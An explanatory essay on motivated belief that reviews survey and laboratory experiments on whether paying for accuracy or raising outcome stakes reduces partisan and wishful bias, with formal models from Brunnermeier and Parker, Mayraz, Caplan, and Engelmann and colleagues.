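# Do accuracy payments and real stakes limit motivated belief?

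## Motivated belief and the idea of paying for accuracy

People sometimes believe something partly because they want it to be true, which psychologists, economists and political scientists call motivated belief. In a well-known American example from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, interviewers for the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked people whether unemployment had got better, stayed about the same or got worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports that over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

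Prior and his co-authors then tried paying people for correct answers. In 2004 and 2008, with a Republican in the White House, they asked representative samples of Americans for economic figures such as the unemployment rate. They offered a randomly chosen part of each sample $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. They called an error congenial if it suited the respondent's own party (a Republican guessing too low on unemployment, a Democrat guessing too high) and uncongenial if it suited the other party. Across ten questions, congenial errors exceeded uncongenial ones by 11.5 percentage points without payment and by 6.1 points with it. On the unemployment questions alone, payment shifted answers in the same direction, but the paper's appendix shows that the shift was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence is for the ten questions together.

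A dollar or two is small compared with party loyalty, so this drop may mean that many respondents already knew the truth and had been giving answers that favored their party. But the money could also have made people think harder or led them to a different belief, and the answers would look the same in each case.

Motivated belief can come from party loyalty, but also from the desire to protect one's self-image and from hopes and fears about the future. Wishful thinking is a form of motivated belief in which a person judges a desired outcome more likely, or a feared one less likely, than the evidence warrants. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) ties it to the desire to feel better about the future.

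### What people say and what they believe

Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, define a belief as a probability distribution over a set of statements, exactly one of which must be true. For a yes-or-no question, the belief is a single probability. Someone who assigns 70% to "unemployment fell" believes that it fell, and someone who assigns 90% believes it with more confidence. The report is what the person says or ticks. It may differ from the belief, and even an honestly ticked answer doesn't show the probability the person assigns to it.

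A Republican who says in a survey that unemployment rose under Barack Obama may know that it fell and choose the answer that makes Obama look bad. Bullock and Lenz call this cheerleading, and it is also known as expressive responding. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) builds a theory of survey answers around it.

Or he may not know. He may then search his memory in a way that turns up mostly bad news from the Obama years, or he may skip the search and follow a rule of thumb, picking whatever makes Obama look bad unless there is overwhelming evidence against it. Bullock and Lenz call both congenial inference, which is guessing on the spot in the direction that suits one's party. A different Republican might have come to the interview already convinced that unemployment rose, after years of choosing his news sources.

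A respondent can also give the same answer while trying to be accurate. If he remembers nothing about the figures but sincerely thinks that Democrats manage the economy badly, his best guess will be "it rose." Bullock and Lenz point out that a partisan gap, meaning an average difference between the answers of the two parties' supporters, can arise in this way without wishful thinking.

It matters whether someone who gives a wrong answer is cheerleading or mistaken, because a person who is cheerleading may still judge governments on their real record when he votes. Bullock and Lenz worry more about the voter who is mistaken. An opponent of taxes who wrongly thinks that an incumbent raised them cannot reward that incumbent for lowering them.

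### Accuracy incentives and outcome stakes

Having "a lot at stake" in a belief can mean having a large accuracy incentive or a large outcome stake. An accuracy incentive is a payment or other reward for a correct answer. An outcome stake is how much the person gains or loses if the belief turns out to be true, whatever they answered.

Engelmann and colleagues built an experiment that separates outcome stakes from accuracy stakes. A participant sees a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and says whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, the experimenters announce which tilt is dangerous. If that tilt appears, there is a one-third probability of a mild electric shock at some point in the next eight seconds. The participant's answer doesn't affect the shock, so the shock is purely an outcome stake. Separately, the participant can win a prize for accuracy, worth €1 in some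 trials and €20 in others. Raising the prize makes a misjudgement more expensive without changing the shock.

A participant who wanted only to maximize her earnings would report the tilt as accurately as she could. Anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now because of what she expects later, works against accuracy. During the few seconds of waiting, it is nicer to think that the patch tilted the safe way.

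Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of stake are usually mixed. A patient waiting for a biopsy result has an enormous outcome stake. Her beliefs can't change the result, but believing that the lump is harmless makes the wait easier to bear, so the stake may push her towards believing it. She may also have reason to be accurate. If she has to decide now whether to take a job abroad or turn up for a further scan, a falsely cheerful estimate could delay her treatment by months. The strength of that reason depends on what she can still do with a correct estimate. If she has no decision to make, being wrong for a week may do her almost no harm, however serious the disease.

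For this reason, evidence about one kind of stake is a poor guide to the other. Some patients who stay too hopeful may have had no reward for accuracy, so their optimism does not show that such rewards fail. Respondents who become more realistic when paid a dollar had little to fear from the true unemployment rate. A more serious illness may make a hopeful belief more comforting and also more harmful to act on, so it is hard to predict whether it will make patients more or less realistic.

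### How an experimenter pays for a belief

The simplest method is a flat bonus, a fixed sum for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. In 2008 Prior and colleagues told the paid group that they would earn $2 for each of five questions they answered correctly. For numerical questions, the researchers decided in advance how close an answer had to be, and they did not reveal the range. They also limited each question to 45 seconds, plus another 45 for anyone who had not answered, to keep people from looking up the answers.

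A flat bonus for correct answers should encourage candour mainly among people who know the answer or nearly know it. If a respondent is offered $1 and is 90% sure that unemployment fell, ticking "rose" for her party's sake cuts her chance of winning from 90% to 10% and costs her 80 cents on average. If she is only 55% sure, the same answer costs her 10 cents on average. If she has no idea, she can guess in her party's favour at no cost.

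Paying for correct answers rewards respondents for giving the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct, whether or not they believe it. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its statistics may still give the official figure to earn the dollar. Prior and colleagues' unemployment questions include the Bureau of Labor Statistics' definition of unemployment, which clarifies what counts as correct but doesn't show whether respondents trust the Bureau. Bullock and Lenz consider a related worry, that paid respondents say what they think a liberal professor wants to hear. They think this problem is serious but limited, as long as some questions have correct answers that favour Republicans.

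A flat bonus reveals which answer a person thinks likelier, and nothing about how much likelier. To measure confidence, Engelmann and colleagues used the matching-probabilities method in their shock experiment. It has four steps:

1. The participant chooses left or right and states how sure she is, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%.
2. The computer draws a random number between 50 and 100.
3. If her stated confidence is at least as high as that number, she wins the prize if her answer is right.
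4. If her stated confidence is lower, her answer no longer counts, and she wins the same prize with the probability that the computer drew.

Suppose the prize is €20 and she is really 70% sure of her answer. If she reports 70 and the computer draws 80, she gets an 80% chance of the prize, which is better than the 70% chance from her own answer. If it draws 60, she keeps her own answer and its 70% chance. Had she reported 90, she would have kept her own answer on a draw of 80, with a 70% chance instead of 80%. Had she reported 55, a draw of 60 would have given her a 60% chance instead of 70%. No draw makes a false report better than the honest one. This holds whether she avoids risk or likes it, because the only possible outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it.

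The penalty for a small distortion is very light, though, because the cost grows with the square of the error. With the €20 prize, if every number between 50 and 100 is equally likely, saying 90 when she believes 70 costs her 80 cents on average, and saying 75 costs 5 cents. With a €1 prize, those costs fall to 4 cents and a quarter of a cent. Mild exaggeration therefore costs very little even when the prize is twenty times larger.

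The method also rewards people for honestly reporting whatever belief they have. If fear of the shock has left someone 90% convinced that the patch tilted the safe way, she expects to do best by saying 90%. Experimenters can therefore use the method to detect sincere but wishful beliefs by comparing people's stated confidence with how often they are right.

### Hedging

But a person who already has a stake in the event can hedge, using the accuracy payment as insurance by betting against the outcome she hopes for.

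A larger accuracy payment can make a hopeful person's answers less optimistic without changing what they believe. Suppose a man will receive £10 if his team wins, and an experimenter offers him another £10 for correctly predicting the result. He thinks the team has a 60% chance of winning. If he predicts a win, he ends up with either £20 or nothing. If he predicts a defeat, he ends up with £10 either way. Predicting a win is worth more on average, £12 against £10, but a cautious man may well prefer the certain £10. He would then look like a pessimist even though he expects his team to win. A £1 bonus would give him much less reason to predict defeat, because he would still end up with either £10 or £1.

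Armantier and Treich (2013) analyze this problem in *Eliciting beliefs* for proper scoring rules, which are payment formulas under which someone who cares only about average winnings does best to report the probability she believes. They describe how the reports of a person who dislikes risk move away from her beliefs when the payments grow, when she has a financial stake in the event, and when she can hedge by taking another action.

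A bet can insure against disappointment as well as financial loss. The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate* recommends betting on one's own side to lose, so that winning, say, $1,000 softens the disappointment of a lost election. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, call this emotional hedging. They also describe an opposing motive, identity signaling, which may lead a fan to refuse the bet because taking it would compromise something he values about himself. Reading his refusal as a forecast would overstate his optimism.

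### What a payment might change

Leaving hedging aside, a payment for accuracy might change the report, the effort that a person puts into finding out, or the belief itself.

If the payment changes only what the respondent reports, she knew all along that unemployment fell and now says so. Her belief hasn't changed, so we would expect her to give the old answer again once the payments stop.

Payment can also make people try harder to find the right answer, which can change what they believe. Prior and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a congenial answer tends to stop searching her memory as soon as she finds one, while someone who wants to be right keeps going. A Democrat who would normally infer high unemployment from the fact that Republicans hold the White House may, for a dollar, notice that this is a poor rule and look for a better one. She might even overcorrect. Her belief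 changes because she uses evidence better, so the evidence has to be available to her. A participant who saw a patch for 150 milliseconds can't see more of it by concentrating harder. Engelmann and colleagues also ran a version in which people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether red or blue dots were in the majority among 100, so a participant who wanted the bonus could count them.

The remaining possibility is that the evidence and the effort stay the same, but the person settles on a less flattering belief because they now stand to lose something by holding the flattering one. This is by far the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because a researcher must first rule out the other two. It also matters when people learn of the reward. Participants in the shock experiment knew the size of the prize before they saw the patch, so it could have affected how they took in the evidence. A survey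 bonus is offered after respondents have spent years reading the news, so it cannot change what they have read.

Bullock and Lenz regard the main limitation of the payment experiments as the fact that money encourages both candour and careful thought, so when the gap shrinks, researchers cannot tell which of the two caused it. Separating them requires another method, such as letting people answer anonymously, which frees them to be candid without giving them a new reason to think carefully.

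All these designs use money as a motive, but consequences can also provide information. The patient eventually gets her result, and an investor sees the balance of the account. An outcome like this, which comes from the world and shows whether an estimate was right, is a ground-truth signal, and the paid experiments supply little of it. Prior and colleagues' respondents learned only at the end of the survey how many questions they had answered correctly. In the shock experiment, participants heard their average score after each block of 18 trials but were not told whether each answer was right, although a shock, when one came, did prove that the dangerous tilt had appeared. Whether consequences correct beliefs therefore depends partly on foresight, meaning whether people become more realistic when they expect an error to hurt them, and partly on learning, meaning whether they become more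 realistic after one has. The learning question also applies to the brain's value predictor, the part of its learning system that estimates how good a situation or plan will turn out to be.

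## What theories of motivated belief predict about incentives

In most theories of motivated belief, a person's beliefs depend on the comfort they give her and on what she expects to lose by acting on them. In the most common version, she weighs the comfort against the loss, so she should become more realistic when she has more to lose from being wrong. Two rival theories agree that people believe what suits them, but predict that paying for accuracy helps only if people respond by finding better evidence.

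### Comfort against the cost of error

Psychologists often describe motivated belief as a conflict between two goals. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, distinguishes the motivation to be accurate from the motivation to arrive at a particular conclusion. She argues that people who want to be accurate use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those they consider most likely to produce it. If a payment strengthens people's motivation to be accurate, it should therefore improve their reasoning.

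Kunda thinks, though, that people can believe what they want to only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A smoker can dwell on a grandfather who smoked and lived to ninety, but he would struggle to convince himself that he doesn't smoke.

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) observe that people who care about the future feel happier now if they overestimate how well their investments will do or how much they will earn. But people also act on these beliefs, perhaps by saving too little, and end up worse off later. In their model, people hold the beliefs that give them the most well-being over time, counting both the present pleasure and the later harm.

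On this account, a little optimism is usually worth having. Someone with accurate beliefs makes the best decision she can, so a tiny error barely worsens her decision, while even a tiny amount of extra hope makes her feel better. As her optimism grows, the damage grows faster than the pleasure, until any further optimism would do more harm than good. If errors become more harmful, she reaches that point at a lower level of optimism.

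In Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 model, overconfidence can be useful. A student with weak willpower may revise for an exam only if he overrates his chances of passing, and he stays confident by forgetting his failures and remembering his successes. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, calls this kind of self-deception instrumental, and the kind that simply feels good hedonic. A larger reward for passing need not make the student more realistic, because his confidence helps him earn it. But if someone is optimistic only because it feels good, the cost-benefit account predicts that higher stakes will make her more realistic.

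The account needs some way for people to choose their beliefs, such as selective memory. Mayraz points out that models of hedonic self-deception simply assume that people can decide what their future selves will believe.

### Rational irrationality

The economist Bryan Caplan has applied the cost-benefit idea to politics. An older theory, rational ignorance, holds that voters know little because they gain little from learning more. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, Caplan imagines a voter who could spend an hour studying politicians' voting records and then switch to a candidate whose policies would be $100 better for her. Her expected gain is $100 multiplied by the probability that her vote decides the election. If that probability is one in ten million, her expected gain from the hour is a thousandth of a cent.

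Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, argues that political and religious beliefs are systematically biased and that people hold them with great certainty. If voters' mistakes were random, ignorance might do little harm. For example, if 90% of voters knew nothing and tossed a coin, they would split about evenly between two candidates, and the informed 10% would decide the election. Caplan explains the bias and certainty by treating irrationality as a normal good, which people want more of as they get richer and less of as they personally lose more by being wrong. In politics the believer loses almost nothing by being wrong, even if society loses a great deal when millions of people vote on the same mistake.

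Caplan calls this rational irrationality, and it implies that paying people for correct political answers should reduce their bias. When Bullock and colleagues found that payments narrowed partisan gaps, they suggested that many respondents had been cheerleading for their party rather than reporting their beliefs. Caplan's blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition* argues that the results fit his theory equally well. On his account, partisans sincerely believe their unpaid answers but show more intellectual self-discipline when they are paid to be right. He prefers this reading because he finds it hard to believe that self-righteous partisans are deliberately deceptive.

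That is an appeal to introspection, and the payments alone can't settle the matter. "Self-discipline" could mean that a paid respondent searches her memory more carefully, or that she gives up a pleasant belief without having thought of anything new. Nobody pays voters for accuracy, so Caplan expects them to show the same bias when voting as in unpaid surveys, whether or not that bias is sincere.

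### The trade-off as a formula

Engelmann and colleagues wrote down a version of the cost-benefit account that fits their shock experiment. Suppose that the patch really tilts right, and that a right tilt is the dangerous one. Let p be the probability that the participant assigns to "right" when she has just seen the patch, say 0.70. She then talks herself into a different probability, b. The model assumes that she ends up with the b that makes her total utility U as large as possible:

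U = ½(1 + 2pb − b²)M − pqZ − σbqZ − λ(p − b)²

The four terms are:

- **Accuracy payoff, ½(1 + 2pb − b²)M.** M is the prize for accuracy, and the rest is her chance of winning it under the matching-probabilities method. The chance is highest when b equals p. Moving b away from p by a distance d lowers the expected payoff by ½d²M. (This is half the cost in the earlier example, because the model lets the computer draw any number from 0 to 100 instead of 50 to 100.)
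- **The shock itself, pqZ.** Z is how bad a shock feels, and q is the probability of a shock if the dangerous tilt appeared, which was one-third in the experiment. This term contains p and not b, since believing that she is safe doesn't protect her.
- **Dread, σbqZ.** This is the distress of waiting. It depends on b, because she fears what she believes is coming. σ measures how much the prospect of a shock weighs on her now, and is zero for someone who feels no dread.
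- **The cost of self-deception, λ(p − b)².** This is the mental cost of departing from what she saw. Engelmann and colleagues assume that λ is larger when the evidence is clearer, so that it is harder to misread a steep tilt than a slight one.

To find the best b, imagine her lowering it a little at a time from p. Each small step brings the same relief from dread, at a rate of σqZ. The steps also get more expensive. At a distance d from p, the next one costs her dM in expected winnings and 2λd in mental effort. She stops when the relief no longer covers the cost, which happens when d(M + 2λ) = σqZ. So she believes in the dangerous tilt less than she should by

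p − b = σqZ / (M + 2λ)

If a left tilt is the dangerous one, she shifts her belief in "right" upwards by the same amount. The measure of wishful thinking, W, is the difference between her belief in the correct answer when that answer is safe and when it is dangerous:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that σqZ = 1 and λ = 5. With a prize of 1, W is 2/11, or about 0.18. Someone whose undistorted belief is 0.70 would end up at 0.61 if the correct answer is dangerous and at 0.79 if it is safe. With a prize of 20, W falls to 2/30, or about 0.07, and the two beliefs are 0.67 and 0.73. The larger prize removes almost two-thirds of the bias without any change in evidence or effort.

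The effect of payment depends heavily on λ. If self-deception takes a lot of mental effort (a high λ), the prize is a small part of what discourages it, and raising the prize changes little. With λ = 100 and σqZ = 20, raising the prize from 1 to 20 lowers W only from 0.20 to 0.18, which an experiment could easily miss. Finding no effect of payment is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it first appears.

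The prediction about outcome stakes is firmer. W is proportional to Z whatever the value of λ, so a shock that is twice as bad should produce twice as much wishful thinking (until beliefs reach 0 or 1). However, some people brace themselves. If expecting a shock makes it hurt less, they also have a reason to be pessimistic, and Engelmann and colleagues show that this pushes beliefs the other way. An experiment then measures the net effect of both motives.

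The formula also applies to the patient waiting for a biopsy result. M is what she loses by acting on a wrong belief, and Z is how bad the disease would be. A more serious disease may raise both. If both double and λ stays the same, W rises, from 0.18 to 0.33 in the example with a prize of 1. The mental strain of self-deception hasn't grown along with her fear, so it does less to counter that fear. A serious illness would make her more realistic only if the loss from a wrong belief rose by more than her fear did.

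### Desires that act like evidence

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) offers a theory in which people don't weigh the benefits of a biased belief against its drawbacks. Mayraz suggests in later work that judgements of how desirable something is may influence judgements of how likely it is. People then make decisions in the ordinary way, using the resulting beliefs, without noticing the bias.

Let p(s) be the probability that a person would assign to some state of the world s if she had nothing at stake, and f(s) what she gains or loses if s is true. Her actual belief, π(s), is

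π(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities are rescaled after the multiplication so that they add up to 1. The number ψ is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a realist. When there are two possibilities, the formula multiplies the odds of the better one by e^(ψ × difference in payoff). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, so an optimist behaves as if her own interest in an outcome were evidence that it will happen.

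When ψ is about 0.69, each unit of payoff doubles the odds a business owner assigns to success. If a neutral observer would give her business a 50% chance and she stands to gain one unit, her odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so she believes the chance is 67%. If she stands to gain two units, her odds go to 4:1, or 80%. But if a neutral observer would already be 95% sure of success, a one-unit gain raises her belief only to about 97%. Bias grows with the stake in the outcome and with uncertainty. Someone who is completely certain shows no bias, because doubling infinite odds doesn't change them.

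Mayraz derives this formula from four assumptions about how stakes affect beliefs:

1. Stakes never turn an impossible event into a possible one, or the reverse.
2. Changing what she would gain in one event doesn't alter the relative likelihood of the other possibilities.
3. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing.
4. Small changes in payoffs have only small effects on beliefs.

He chose them because they keep the mathematics simple, and he writes that the model is surely too simple to be empirically correct.

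The formula omits the accuracy payment because of the order of events. A person first learns what she stands to gain or lose, together with some evidence, and forms her belief from those. She then makes a choice, such as which price to predict. The payment depends on that choice, so it comes too late to affect the belief. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Mayraz allows for one indirect effect, since a person who expects to make an important decision may gather more information beforehand.

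Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, puts his theory next to Brunnermeier and Parker's for an experiment in which people predict the price of wheat. "Farmers" earn more if the price turns out high and "bakers" earn more if it turns out low, and everyone also receives a bonus for accuracy. If a person's undistorted forecast follows a bell curve, both theories predict that she shifts its middle in the direction she hopes for. The size of the shift is

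- Brunnermeier and Parker: [η/(1 − η)] × κV/α
- Mayraz: ψ × κV

Here κ is how much she gains when the price moves by one unit in her favour, V is the variance of the undistorted forecast (how uncertain she is), α is the scale of the accuracy bonus, and η is the weight she gives to anticipatory utility relative to the money she will actually receive. Bias depends on κ and V in the same way in both expressions, but the effect of α differs. Making the bonus five times larger should cut the bias by four-fifths in Brunnermeier and Parker's model and leave it unchanged in Mayraz's. Mayraz tested this by varying the bonus, and larger bonuses did not reduce the bias.

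Mayraz also objects that cost-benefit models imply extreme bias when little depends on being right, and none when a great deal does. The objection about low stakes applies to Brunnermeier and Parker's expression, which becomes enormous as α approaches zero, but not to Engelmann and colleagues' formula, where the mental cost λ keeps the bias moderate even without payment (in the example, W is 0.20 when M is zero). The objection about high stakes applies to both. In Mayraz's own theory, a large bias can persist in the most important decisions if the evidence leaves enough uncertainty.

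Larger outcome stakes can even be harmful. Mayraz describes an optimistic investor who can put part of her savings into an asset that will either double the money or lose it. Suppose the chance of doubling is 60% and her ψ is 1. With nothing invested she has no bias, and under the usual assumptions about her attitude to risk she invests 20% of her savings. Because she now has something to gain, her estimate of the chance of doubling rises to 69%. If she can revise her investment, she raises it to 38%. Similarly, a longer prison sentence gives an optimistic criminal a stronger wish to believe that the police won't catch him, and beyond a certain point harsher sentences deter him less. Mayraz admits that this result assumes the criminal takes the sentence as given and misjudges only the chance of getting caught. The theory doesn't settle in advance which beliefs can be distorted.

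The formula is also consistent with people making a trade-off. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) models beliefs as a choice, in which a person picks the belief that gives her the highest expected payoff, minus a penalty for the mental effort of departing from the evidence. If relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, determines that penalty, then the best belief is exactly the one in Mayraz's formula, and ψ measures how easy self-deception is for her. Since a person could trade comfort against mental effort and still ignore the prize, the disagreement about payments comes down to whether people take account of the losses from acting on a mistaken belief.

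### A limit set by the evidence

Engelmann and colleagues found that larger prizes did not reduce wishful thinking in the tasks where trying harder didn't improve performance, and they revised their model. In the revised version, self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit and is impossible beyond it. The limit depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. This is close to Kunda's idea that people need a justification that seems reasonable, since ambiguous evidence offers more such justifications.

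If people always go as far as the limit, W is twice the limit, once for each direction, and neither the prize nor the shock affects it. Suppose the evidence allows a participant to shift her belief by 0.09, and her dread, σqZ, is 5. Self-deception now carries no penalty of its own, so λ = 0 in the earlier formula, and the shift she would like to make is σqZ/M. That is 0.25 with a prize of 20 and 5 with a prize of 1, which is far more than a probability can change. In both cases she shifts her belief by only 0.09, so W is 0.18.

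A payment can still help if it leads her to gather better evidence. If counting the red and blue dots leaves room for a shift of only 0.03, W falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The payment can work even if she doesn't know that she is prone to wishful thinking, as long as it makes her try harder and trying harder improves her evidence.

A larger outcome stake has no such effect. Someone whose bias is already at its limit can't become more biased just because she has more to fear. But someone who understands that vague evidence leaves more room for hope may look less carefully when more is at stake, as a patient might leave a hospital letter unopened. Her bias would then rise with the stake.

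The effect of very large payments is less clear. If people are still weighing costs and benefits within the limit, a large enough prize should reduce self-deception directly. In the example, this happens above a prize of about 56, where the participant's preferred shift drops below 0.09. But Engelmann and colleagues also suggest that self-deception may be closer to an automatic process that only the precision of the evidence constrains. In that case, no payment would reduce it directly. Experiments with prizes of £10 or €20 can't distinguish between these possibilities, which matters for anyone drawing conclusions about careers or health from laboratory results.

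All three accounts predict more bias when the evidence is more ambiguous, so confirming this favours none of them. The most useful test is to raise the accuracy payment while holding the evidence fixed. Raising the outcome stake helps separate Mayraz's account from the revised model of Engelmann and colleagues. The table shows the predicted change in wishful thinking when one factor rises and the others stay fixed.

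| What rises | Cost-benefit account | Mayraz's theory | Limit set by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy payment, with the same evidence | Less bias | No change | No change, except perhaps for very large payments |
| Outcome stake | More bias | More bias | No change, unless people start to avoid evidence |
| Ambiguity | More bias | More bias | More bias |
| Scope for effort to improve the evidence | Less bias if people make the effort; payment works both directly and through effort | Less bias if people make the effort; payment works only through effort | Less bias if people make the effort; payment works only through effort, except perhaps when very large |

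## The first experiments that paid for partisan facts

The theories above are about what people come to believe. Bullock and colleagues instead modelled what people choose to report in a survey, then ran two experiments based on the model. Their model is useful mainly because it helps identify which respondents a payment can influence.

### When a respondent cheers for her party

In the model, a respondent values an answer for three reasons. She likes to be honest, she may earn money if the answer is correct, and she may enjoy making her party look good. Suppose a survey in early 2012 asks a Democrat whether unemployment has risen or fallen since Barack Obama took office. (It had risen by half a percentage point.) "Fell" is the answer that suits her party. Let p be the probability she assigns to "fell", I the payment for a correct answer, and c her taste for cheering. The two answers are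 then worth

- "Fell": (1 + I)p + c
- "Rose": (1 + I)(1 − p)

The 1 in each line is the value of honesty. Bullock and colleagues assume that the honesty value of an answer equals the probability that it is true, and they measure I and c on the same scale. So I = 1 means that she cares as much about the money as about being honest. She says "fell" when it is worth more to her than "rose", which happens when

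c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If she gives "fell" a 30% chance, she will say it without payment only if her c is above 0.4. When I = 1, her c must be above 0.8. Someone whose c is 0.6 will therefore say "fell" without payment and "rose" with it, though her belief is the same. If she gives "fell" only a 10% chance, the payment raises the cut-off from 0.8 to 1.6, which is enough to deter someone much keener to cheerlead.

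At 50%, the cut-off is zero however large the payment, so even a faint wish to help her party determines her answer. A Republican who is just as unsure will say "rose". They give opposite answers although they hold the same belief, and no payment for correct answers will change that.

Payment also doesn't affect a Democrat who thinks "fell" is more likely to be right, since she is already giving the answer she would bet on. The model therefore predicts that payment narrows a partisan gap only where supporters of both parties share a fairly confident belief and don't care too much about cheering. But the model leaves out effort by treating p as fixed, and a real respondent might think harder for the money and arrive at a different p.

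### Adding a paid "don't know"

To reach people who are unsure, Bullock and colleagues add a third option. "Don't know" is worth V + D, where V is the satisfaction of admitting ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer, and D is any payment for doing so. The Democrat prefers "don't know" to "rose" when V + D is greater than (1 + I)(1 − p). She prefers it to "fell" when V + D is greater than (1 + I)p + c, so she goes on saying "fell" only if

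c > V + D − (1 + I)p

(The 2013 working paper prints a different cut-off, (V + D)/(p(1 + I)), which does not follow from these utilities.)

For illustration, they set I = 1, D = 0.75 and V = 0.5, which makes "don't know" worth 1.25. For a Democrat who gives "fell" a 50% chance and has a c of 0.2, "fell" is worth 1.2 and "rose" is worth 1.0. She says "fell" if those are her only options, but switches to "don't know" if it is available. A Democrat with the same c who gives "fell" a 30% chance still says "rose", which is worth 1.4 to her. So the extra payment for "don't know" attracts mainly respondents whose answers don't change when they are paid only for correct answers.

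Without payments, the first of these women would still answer "fell" if the form offered "don't know", because "fell" is worth 0.7 to her and "don't know" is worth 0.5.

### The prize draw of 2008

In October 2008, weeks before the presidential election between Obama and John McCain, Bullock and colleagues asked 626 people questions in a national internet survey. A randomly chosen half answered under ordinary survey conditions. For each correct answer, the others received one entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Everyone had 20 seconds per question and no "don't know" option. The analysis covers the 419 people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans.

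Ten of the questions related to party politics, covering American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, the economy under George W. Bush, Bush's approval ratings and the ages of the two candidates. Two more were about the price of gold on a day in January 1980 and the year Bangladesh became independent. Hardly anyone knows these answers, so the prize group should have done better on both questions if the prize had led people to look things up. But the share of correct answers was the same in both groups, at 1% for gold and 3% for Bangladesh.

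To compare questions, Bullock and colleagues placed every answer on a scale from 0 (most favourable to Republicans) to 1 (most favourable to Democrats). On the question about how unemployment had changed since Bush took office, for example, "increased" scored 1, "stayed the same" 0.5 and "decreased" 0. Without the prize, Democrats averaged 0.77 on this question and Republicans 0.60.

Two of the ten questions produced almost no partisan gap. One was about the budget deficit, which about nine in ten supporters of each party correctly said had grown under Bush. On the other eight, the gap averaged 0.118 in the unpaid group and 0.053 in the prize group, which is 55% smaller. The gap was smaller in the prize group on all eight questions, but with about 400 answers to each, only the difference on Bush's approval rating was statistically significant on its own. Choosing the eight questions by their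 gaps in the unpaid group slightly exaggerates that group's average gap, because some of those gaps will have been large by luck. With only two questions left out, this can't explain much of the 55% difference.

According to the instructions, the average chance of winning the $200 prize was about 1 in 100, so the draw was worth $2 on average, or about 17 cents for each of the twelve questions. Bullock and colleagues infer that more than half of the gap may come from people who value partisan answers at less than 17 cents each. The 17-cent figure is shaky because people may value a chance at $200 at more than $2, and they could also infer from the prize that someone would mark their answers.

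The same experiment bears on how political scientists explain votes. They often use survey answers about the economy and similar matters as a measure of what voters know, then test how well those answers predict the vote. In the unpaid group, people whose answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Obama, compared with 13 points in the prize group. This difference is consistent with some people first picking a candidate and then picking facts to match, in which case studies based on unpaid answers would overstate how far perceptions of the facts drive votes. But the prize may instead have led people to replace partisan guesses with other guesses. The answers would then predict the vote less well even though they were no closer to what voters really thought.

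### Cash for answers in 2012

Bullock and colleagues ran the second experiment in spring 2012 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents moved a slider along a line to estimate, for example, how much the unemployment rate had changed under Obama. An answer counted as correct if the slider, which covered up to a sixth of the line, overlapped the true figure.

Everyone first answered five questions for no extra money. They then answered those five again along with two new ones, and the terms depended on the group:

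- 89 partisans received a flat 50 cents for the second round, whatever they answered.
- 327 received a fixed sum for each correct answer. The sum varied at random between respondents, from 10 cents to $1.
- 379 received the same range of sums for correct answers and could also earn a fifth, a quarter or a third of that sum by ticking "don't know".

Bullock and colleagues again kept only the questions with a partisan gap, this time judging by the first-round answers, which left ten of the twelve. In the second round, the gap was 0.145 of the scale with the flat fee and 0.058, or 60% smaller, with payment for correct answers. When they also paid for "don't know", the gap was 0.028, 80% smaller than with the flat fee.

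On the question about unemployment under Bush, these gaps mean that Democrats' estimates of the change were about 0.9 percentage points higher than Republicans' with the flat fee, 0.4 points higher when correct answers earned money, and 0.2 points higher when "don't know" did too. In the four decades before the survey, the unemployment rate moved by 0.9 points or more in only about a quarter of years. A voter who misjudges a president's record by that much could mistake an ordinary year for a very good or very bad one, while an error of 0.2 points matters far less.

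The flat-fee group is small, so the starting gap of 0.145 is uncertain by about 0.055 either way. Repeating a question with a bonus attached may also make respondents suspect that their first answer was wrong. The two new questions avoid this problem. On those, the gap went from 0.109 with the flat fee to 0.047 with payment for correct answers. This is a similar proportional fall, but there were too few answers to rule out chance.

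The size of the payment mattered less than one might expect. The table shows the estimated gap at each level of payment for correct answers, with no payment for "don't know".

| Payment per correct answer | Partisan gap | Fall from the flat-fee group |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat fee) | 0.145 | |
| $0.10 | 0.063 | 56% |
| $0.25 | 0.053 | 63% |
| $0.50 | 0.049 | 66% |
| $0.75 | 0.084 | 42% |
| $1.00 | 0.029 | 80% |

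Paying ten cents for a correct answer produced most of the reduction in the partisan gap. The gap was smaller still at $1, but the difference between $0.10 and $1 is only just significant by a lenient statistical test, and the result at $0.75 doesn't fit the pattern. Adding the estimated effects of paying $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know" gives a gap of zero. However, under the random assignment only about a dozen partisans would have faced that combination, so the zero is more an extrapolation than an observation.

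### What people admit when "don't know" pays

When "don't know" earned money, respondents chose it for 48% of the questions. Another group, which received a flat fee regardless of its answers, chose it for only 15%. Evidently, many people know that they don't know these facts but won't normally say so.

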